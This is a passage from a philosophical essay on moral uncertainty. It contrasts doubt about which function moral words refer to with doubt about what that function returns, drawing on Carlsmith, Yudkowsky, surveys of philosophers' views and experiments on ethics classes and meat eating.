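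3. So "x is right" attributes that property to x, and is true if and only if x has it.
4. So x is right if and only if x maximizes the satisfaction of desires.

Hambly and Yeo do not dispute the argument's logic. They deny, on three grounds, that it can give anyone a new reason to believe its conclusion, even someone who has good reasons to believe both premises.

The most important consideration is that people don't accept that a property matters morally until they have checked. They may check by judging particular acts and seeing whether the right ones have the property, by considering the property directly, or by adjusting their principles and judgements until they fit together. A theory of what "right" refers to has to fit how people use the word, which includes this checking. If a linguist told Nadia that her community's use of "right" responds to people's past wishes, she would still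 want to know why past wishes matter.

Hambly and Yeo also object that the argument assumes what it is supposed to establish. They compare it to seeing animals at a zoo that look like zebras, concluding that they are zebras, and inferring that they are not mules painted to look like zebras. The animals' appearance supports the conclusion that they are zebras only if we have already ruled out painted mules, so it can't give us a reason to rule them out. Similarly, philosophers often defend a theory of reference by showing that it makes enough of our moral judgements true. This defence assumes that those judgements are true, so the theory can't then give us a reason to believe them.

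Their remaining objection is that a theory of reference is not needed to reach the ethical conclusion. If Jones kicks a ball between two white posts, we may infer that he has scored, and therefore that people are playing football. But the kick is evidence of a game even if the referee disallows the goal. Similarly, the moral judgements that support a theory of reference would support the ethical conclusion without it.

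The objection about the detour is weaker when the theory gives an answer about a new kind of case. Suppose A and B agree on every act that Nadia feels sure about and differ on the care home. Her confident judgements can't directly favour either candidate. But if they also support a rule F, and F applied to her brain returns B, the theory has given an answer that those judgements didn't give directly. Similarly, people calibrate a thermometer with ice and boiling water, then use it to measure unknown temperatures. Hambly and Yeo consider a related reply to their zoo argument and think it is unlikely to succeed as long as philosophers assume the judgements they start from without checking them. They allow that someone who has checked those judgements could use them to support a theory of reference. Nadia would then have to do some ethics before she could use the theory.

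These objections apply to some rules more than others. If Jackson's "right" refers to whatever fits the platitudes people accept now, nobody has checked whether the resulting property matters. If it refers to whatever fits the platitudes they would accept after debate and criticism, that check may be part of the debate, and Hambly and Yeo concede that the only remaining objection to this version may be that it is a detour. The same should be true of a rule that extrapolates Nadia's values through moral argument. But then working out F(b) means going through the moral arguments, which she would have been doing anyway.

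The Schroeters give the best reply. They imagine two researchers, Faith and Charity, watching someone throw darts at a wall with two targets, a hexagon and an ovoid. Faith wants to know which way of throwing is most reliable, and Charity wants to know which target the thrower is aiming at. The Schroeters say Faith can't answer her question until Charity has answered hers. Similarly, we can't tell which ways of forming moral judgements are reliable until we know what those judgements are about, so a theory of reference has to come first after all.

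Hambly and Yeo answer that the targets may overlap. If most overhand throws land where the hexagon and the ovoid overlap, Faith knows that throwing overhand is reliable whichever target the thrower has in mind. Rival theories of reference probably overlap too, since they are likely to agree that it is right to help someone when you sacrifice nothing by doing so. We therefore don't have to choose a theory before trusting methods that give the verdicts they agree on.

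This answer works for the easy cases but leaves the hard ones open. Suppose 80 of 100 overhand throws land in the overlap between the hexagon and the ovoid, and the other 20 land only in the hexagon. Faith can say that the method hits the target at least 80% of the time. The other 20 throws are hits if the thrower is aiming at the hexagon and misses if the target is the ovoid. Nadia's judgement about the care home is like one of those 20 throws. Her intuitions may be excellent wherever A and B agree, but that doesn't show which one they follow when A and B disagree.

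### What remains separate

Nadia therefore has to rely on some moral judgements to settle F, and her judgements about F may change once she sees what it implies. If A turned out to approve of moving her father simply because the home had a nicer car park, she would probably decide that A was not the moral function, and perhaps that the rule that led to A was wrong. She would then have learned something about which function is hers by calculating an output.

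She can still separate the two questions by supposing an answer to one of them. Suppose F is correct, b describes her brain, and F returns a single function for her. Finding that function would help with every moral question she faces, while applying it to the care home would help only with that case. A returns the same verdict whether or not she accepts it as the moral function, so she can work out what it returns for the care home without deciding whether to accept it, just as someone can multiply 7,919 by 12 without knowing what is in the envelope.

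## Which uncertainty is larger in practice

Nadia has limited time before she must decide about the care home. She could spend it finding out which function her moral words refer to or working out what the candidate functions return, so it would help her to know which uncertainty is larger. "Larger" can refer to the share of her doubt that each kind accounts for, which the variance model measures. It can also refer to the effect on her decisions, since even a lot of doubt may make no difference to what she should do. Or it can refer to how much doubt she would remove with a given amount of work, such as a month of reading.

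### One decision measured in three ways

An invented example shows that these measures can disagree. Leila runs a foundation that may pay for a dam, which would bring electricity to a poor town and flood a valley where nobody lives. She knows all the relevant facts. She has two equally likely candidates for the moral function, one that counts only people and one that also values wild places for their own sake. Each returns a number for how much better or worse the dam would be than doing nothing. She expects 80 from the candidate that counts only people and 10 from the other.

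The dam has a tiny chance of bursting and killing people downstream, who will get none of the electricity. Both of Leila's numbers depend on how a small risk of death for a few people compares with modest benefits for many, and she hasn't worked that out. She thinks there is a 90% chance that doing so would add 10 points to both numbers, and a 10% chance that it would subtract 90 points from both.

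Uncertainty about which function moral words refer to contributes 1,225 to the variance of the dam's value, and the unfinished step contributes 900. The first therefore accounts for 58% of her uncertainty.

For her decision, however, identification doesn't matter. If she found out which candidate was correct, she would expect either 80 or 10, and she would pay for the dam in both cases. The calculation could change her mind. There is a 10% chance that it would lower her overall expectation from 45 to −45, and she would then refuse and avoid an expected loss of 45 points. Finishing the calculation is therefore worth 4.5 points to her on average, while identifying the function is worth nothing. (This assumes that she can average numbers from different candidates, which philosophers dispute.)

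Suppose Leila has a month to spare. The calculation is so long that a month of work might remove only 45 of the 900. If she instead spent the month thinking about times she had objected to the loss of a forest or marsh, she might remove 245 of the 1,225. By this measure identification again matters more, but only because the calculation is slow. If another foundation had already published the result, she could read it in an afternoon.

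We also have to decide which questions to include before we can say which kind of uncertainty is larger in general. Most moral questions people answer in a day, such as whether to return a dropped wallet, involve almost no doubt of either kind.

### A psychology that people share

The main reasons for thinking that output uncertainty is larger come from Yudkowsky. In *The Meaning of Right* he finds "much cause to hope for overlap and coherence" among neurologically intact humans. He thinks it reasonable to doubt whether any present disagreement is unresolvable, even one that seems to be about values. His reasons are that humans share a psychology and bring the same preferences for symmetry, simplicity and universal principles to their moral arguments. If he is right, many disputes that seem to involve two different functions are about what one function returns.

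Evolutionary theory gives some reason to expect people's moral functions to be similar. Natural selection takes a very long time to build machinery with many interdependent parts, and such machinery works only if nearly every member of the species inherits all the parts. Human eyes therefore have the same basic design. If moral judgement relies on similarly complicated machinery, that machinery should have the same basic design in everyone too. But eyes still differ in colour and sharpness, and a small difference between two moral functions could produce opposite verdicts on a close question.

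A function that everyone shares could also be unidentified, but it would be easier to identify because everyone's verdicts would be evidence about it. Nadia could then learn about her own function by studying strangers' verdicts.

### The change of view on slavery

Yudkowsky's usual example of moral change is the end of slavery, when slaves' lives "went from having no value to having value". He doubts that anyone in the distant past argued that slaves were better off as slaves, although people did later. That defence makes sense only if slaves' welfare matters, so the people who used it had either accepted part of the case against slavery or needed to answer others who had.

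He describes the change as the discovery of a mistake. Our ancestors thought they should enslave defeated enemies, and they were wrong. If so, people used the moral function every day for thousands of years without working out that it condemned slavery. They had a great deal of output uncertainty, and most of them probably felt none of it. We therefore can't estimate our own output uncertainty by counting the questions we feel unsure about, because some verdicts that seem obvious to us may also come from unfinished calculations.

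But a change of function could have left the same historical record. Suppose an ancient slaveholder would still have approved of slavery after hearing every argument he could follow. His descendants would then have acquired a different function, and we would call the change progress because we judge it by our own. It would help to know how much of the change came from people being persuaded by arguments and how much from new generations growing up with different views. Even evidence of persuasion would leave some doubt, since arguments can mislead people as well as correct them.

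Yudkowsky's other reason is the enormous number of arguments that nobody has considered, but that number doesn't show how much considering them would change our moral views. The arguments Nadia has never heard may include three that would reverse her view of the care home, or none. The history of slavery is better evidence, because it suggests people can be badly wrong about an important question for a very long time.

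He suggests that full knowledge and a million years of thought might bring two people's views much closer together, but adds, "Or it might not."

### Where familiar cases stop helping

In population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, uncertainty about which function moral words refer to can be larger. Suppose 1,000 people each have a welfare of 10, and another 100 could come into existence with a welfare of 5 and lives worth living, without making anyone else worse off. Total welfare would rise from 10,000 to 10,500, but average welfare would fall from 10 to about 9.5. A function that ranks outcomes by total welfare would therefore rank creating these people above not creating them, while one that uses average welfare would rank it below.

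When the number of people stays the same, these two functions always give the same ranking, because the average is the total divided by a fixed number. Someone could judge a million cases about helping existing people without any verdict fitting one function better than the other. Each function's answer about the extra 100 people takes only seconds to work out, so anyone torn between the two has identification uncertainty and hardly any output uncertainty.

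Candidate functions may also disagree about unfamiliar minds. When a person breaks a leg, the injury, the pain and the wish for it to stop usually occur together, so functions that give moral weight to different ones will agree in nearly every such case. They may disagree about an insect that avoids injury without feeling anything, or about a machine that has goals but no sensations.

Calculation can still help people identify a function. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) imagines Cindy, who tries to increase average welfare but would switch to increasing the total if she learned more about what her principle implies. For example, suppose 1,000 people have miserable lives with a welfare of −10. Adding 100 people whose lives are slightly less miserable, at −5, would raise the average to about −9.5, so it counts as an improvement under the average function. Cindy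 would then know that the average function was not hers.

### Different idealized versions of one person

Carlsmith's essay examines what he calls idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealized version of that person would value it. This had been something like his best guess about metaethics. The view resembles Chappell's reading of Yudkowsky, on which idealized desires fix what "right" refers to. Carlsmith asks which idealization we should use, and whether different ones would give the same result.

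He compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips!" in a slot for its goal. They could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then check the slot to confirm that the goal had not changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs that the idealization procedure has to turn into values. On this view, a person's true values are whatever the procedure produces, so nobody has a separate standard to check the result against.

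We might try to idealize someone by giving them full information. Joe Carlsmith thinks that a being with full information would be more like a god than a well-read Joe, so he imagines a "galaxy Joe" with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines. He can't explain its appeal, but he insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know how to tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has turned into an alien.

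He gives a more ordinary example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. An altruist learns that it would convert him too, and that he would then find egoism the more compelling view of life. An idealization that includes the novel would make him an egoist, while one that leaves it out might not. The altruist can't learn from more information about the world whether the novel would show him something true about his values or just change them.

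Carlsmith considers using people's own attitudes to determine how to idealize them. But someone may be as conflicted about this as about everything else. And if we treat their present views about idealization as final, they can never be wrong about those views. If we use their idealized views instead, we first need to know how to idealize them. Any stopping point also seems arbitrary. We could define someone's values as what ten copies of them would want after a thousand years of thought, but we could just as well choose a hundred copies or a billion years.

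Carlsmith also discusses whether uncertainty about one's values is just logical uncertainty about a computation one is already running. If it were, Nadia would only need to finish the computation. Carlsmith doubts that most people have such a determinate plan. He imagines Bob designing a moral parliament, an assembly in which representatives of different moral views debate and vote. Bob's design might depend on the weather or what he had for breakfast, and so might his answer if we asked which of his designs best represented his real plan.

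This is a strong argument that people could be very uncertain about the reference-fixing rule, and that more calculation would not remove this uncertainty, since they don't know which calculation to do. But it does not show how often different idealizations disagree. Carlsmith allows that they might converge, or at least agree on many questions. For example, he says none of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to spend his resources on torturing cats or eating bricks.

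### Values that are not yet settled

If different idealizations disagree and nothing makes one of them correct, a person's values may not be settled, in which case there is no hidden answer for her to be ignorant of. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He thinks that subjectivists may have to create their values partly by choosing, and that a person's idealized self does not bind her. When the thought that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, distressed a friend, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and try to become somebody else.

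This can happen without strange idealizations, as with a hypothetical couple who agree to treat their two children equally. Years later, one child needs expensive medical care. "Equally" could mean spending the same amount on each child or giving each the same chance of a good life. If the couple never considered the difference, and would lean towards either answer depending on who raised the subject, a complete record of their thoughts might not contain an answer, in which case they would have to decide now what to care about.

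Many moral doubts may be like this, particularly doubts about situations people have never faced. They don't all matter. If both meanings of "equally" would lead the couple to pay for the treatment, they can leave the question open.

Unsettled values need a different remedy from ignorance, and someone who mistakes an unsettled value for an undiscovered one may wait years for evidence that doesn't exist. Mistaking an undiscovered value for an unsettled one may be worse. A slaveholder who found the arguments against slavery uncomfortable could have said that his values didn't extend to slaves and that he was free to decide for himself. If those values would have condemned slavery after more thought, he would have been using his freedom to choose as an excuse to stop thinking. Before deciding that a value is unsettled, a person should at least have heard good arguments on each side and found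 that they lead her to different conclusions.

### What professional philosophers believe

Philosophers have spent more time than most people on these questions, so the pattern of their disagreements provides some evidence. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report an online survey from October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers worldwide who publish in English or teach in one of six English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. For each question, respondents could accept or lean toward one or more answers.

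The respondents disagreed a great deal about moral theory, with 37% favoring virtue ethics (judging acts by the character they express), 32% deontology (judging acts mainly by duties), and 31% consequentialism (judging acts by their results). Yet 75% said capital punishment is impermissible, and 82% said abortion is permissible in the first three months of pregnancy when there are no special circumstances. People who disagree about the general theory can evidently agree on many cases, as we would expect if their candidate functions overlap. But philosophers might also agree because they have similar backgrounds and politics.

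Another pair of questions concerned runaway trolleys. When respondents could save five people by switching the trolley to a track where it would kill one, 63% said they ought to switch. When they could save five only by pushing a man off a footbridge, 22% said they ought to push. At least two in five respondents therefore treated the cases differently, although the numbers of deaths are the same. Their answers fit two explanations. Their moral functions may rank using someone's body as worse than redirecting a threat, or the thought of pushing a man may cause a performance error.

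In Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers, 48% thought eating animals and animal products was permissible in ordinary circumstances, 27% accepted vegetarianism, and 18% accepted veganism. If the disagreement came mainly from unfinished calculation, and ethicists had got further with that calculation, we would expect them to agree more. There is only weak evidence of this. Among all respondents, 45% accepted vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 49% of specialists in normative ethics. Bourget and Chalmers also mention an earlier study by Schwitzgebel and colleagues with a larger gap, where 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively. Neither comparison shows that studying ethics changed anyone's mind, since people who worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists.

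Thirty of the questions had appeared in a 2009 survey, so Bourget and Chalmers could compare the answers of people who took part both times. Most swings towards or away from a position were under 2%, so the overall balance of opinion in this group apparently changed little in eleven years. But these are net figures, and a tenth of the group could have moved in each direction without producing any swing. Even a large swing would not show whether people had corrected a calculation or acquired a different function, because the survey recorded what they believed at each date, not why they changed their minds.

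The survey also gives some evidence of disagreement about the reference-fixing rule. About 880 philosophers answered a question about what determines reference in general. Of these, 46% favoured a causal theory, the family that includes Boyd's rule, and 22% favoured a descriptive theory, which is closer to Jackson's. Another 15% favoured a deflationary view, on which there is little to say about reference beyond platitudes such as "'water' refers to water". Someone who deferred to these experts would be quite unsure which rule to use, though some of the rules might still select the same function.

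### What students ate after a class

Experiments are better than surveys at showing that arguments cause people to change their views. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at the University of California, Riverside. Some students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that eating meat is unethical, and discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. They could also watch a video with footage from factory farms. The others did the same with an article and a video about giving to charity.

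About a week later, 43% of the students in the meat groups agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% in the charity groups. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases of at least $4.99 that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat groups and stayed at 52% in the charity groups. Of the three researchers, Cokelet and Singer had expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel had expected no detectable difference.

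All the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians, and many students had watched at least part of the video, so it was unclear what had influenced them. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) repeated the experiment with 730 students, used teaching assistants whose diets varied, and showed the video to only half of the groups. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% before the class to 54% a few days after it, with no difference between students who saw the video and those who didn't. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%.

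These results show that about an hour of reading and discussion can change the stated moral view of roughly one student in six. That removes an impressive amount of doubt for the effort, but the case is favourable, because the researchers chose a subject on which they thought students' opinions were probably unstable.

A student who changed her mind may have done so for any of three reasons. She may have learned how farms treat animals, which would reduce situational uncertainty. She may already have believed that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a small pleasure, and noticed for the first time that this applies to her lunch. On the fixed-computation view, she would then have corrected a calculation. Or she may have wanted to agree with her classmates, and her verdict might then have changed without getting any closer to what her moral function returns. The students' answers and receipts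 would look the same in all three cases. The repeat experiment showed that opinions could change without the film, but it did not separate the effects of the facts in the article, the argument and the group.

The effect's duration might seem to help, since people who correct an arithmetic mistake don't usually go back to the wrong answer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante with 215 students in economics classes. Half of the classes heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. Those students' share of purchases containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then returned almost to its earlier level by the end of the academic year. *Changing Hearts and Plates* reports a randomized trial of pro-vegan pamphlets that covered about 200,000 meals. The trial found small effects within the semester for some groups and no significant long-term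 effect overall.

But these figures measure purchases, and people often do what they think is wrong. A student might have gone back to buying burgers while still convinced by the argument. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating it at about the same rate. We would need to know what the students believed at the end of the year, and whether those who had changed their minds back could give a reason.

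A better experiment could use a criterion that Carlsmith discusses. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message, that counts against calling the resulting change of mind insight. For each side of the question, researchers could give some students a good argument and others an equally eloquent argument with an obvious gap. If both kinds of argument worked equally well, eloquence or social pressure would be the likely cause. If only the good arguments worked, correction would be more plausible. The test would not be conclusive, because the researchers would have to decide which arguments were good. Carlsmith also points out that people become attached to their home towns and families, and would have become attached to others in the same way, but we don't usually call this brainwashing.

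### Cruelty, meat and happy people

No study has measured how much each kind of ignorance contributes to uncertainty about a particular moral question. The rankings for the three questions below are judgements based on the arguments and evidence so far, and a reader who considers different candidate functions could rank the two kinds differently.

People have almost no doubt that torturing a cat for fun is wrong. It is wrong under nearly every candidate function that anyone takes seriously, and working that out takes hardly any calculation. The little doubt that remains is probably about which function moral words refer to, because some unlikely candidate might give animals no weight.

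Eating animals is harder to classify because it raises several questions. For meat from factory farms, output uncertainty is probably larger among people who accept that the animals suffer. Most of them already think it is wrong to hurt an animal without a good reason, but they haven't worked out whether enjoying its meat is a good enough reason. The students' response to a single article fits this reading, though it doesn't prove it. For some animals, the facts about consciousness matter more. When Bourget and Chalmers asked which groups include conscious members, 89% of respondents accepted cats, 65% fish and 35% flies. For a hen that has lived well and dies painlessly, identification uncertainty may be larger, because the answer depends on whether the moral function counts the loss of an animal's future as a harm.

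Identification uncertainty is probably larger on the question of whether it is good to create additional happy people. The total and average functions agree about everyone who already exists, and it is easy to calculate what each returns for the 100 extra people. A third candidate might give no weight to creating people at all. Calculation uncertainty still matters, as in Cindy's case. The total function ranks 20,000 people with a welfare of 1 above 1,000 people with a welfare of 10, which many find hard to accept. But if someone has rarely thought about the subject and feels pulled in several directions, it is quite possible that their moral words don't yet refer to any particular function.

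The ranking changes if we measure uncertainty by its effect on decisions. Few people worry about whether a larger population would be better, while millions choose what to eat every day. But a government deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction would need to know whether it is a loss if happy future generations never exist. If it is, that loss could outweigh everything else in the calculation. Uncertainty about what the function returns may therefore be larger in most everyday disputes, while uncertainty about which function moral words refer to has more influence over a few decisions with very large consequences.

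### What further work could reduce

Brain science could reduce ignorance about the facts that the reference-fixing rule takes as input. It might show which processes produce moral verdicts, how fear or fatigue alters them, and how similar they are in different people. This would help test the argument from shared psychology. But scientists would still need the rule, and if a person's values are unsettled, a brain scan couldn't reveal an answer because there isn't one.

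Research on how people use moral words could help with the rule itself. Researchers could ask large numbers of people about Moral Twin Earth. They could also test whether people call a verdict mistaken when the person who made it would withdraw it after more thought, and whether they still do when that person would never withdraw it. A rule that contradicted most of these answers would be less plausible. Researchers could eliminate rules this way more easily than they could choose between the remaining ones.

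Longer reflection is the main way to reduce output uncertainty, and it can also reduce identification uncertainty, as it did for Cindy. It may also settle an unsettled value, although the person would then be forming the value rather than discovering it. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested improving our judgement in small steps, with each improved version of ourselves approving the next. The commenter thought this would work well while there were obvious faults to fix, such as being in too much danger to think clearly. After a few steps, though, people would face hard questions about which idealization is best, and then the original moral questions.
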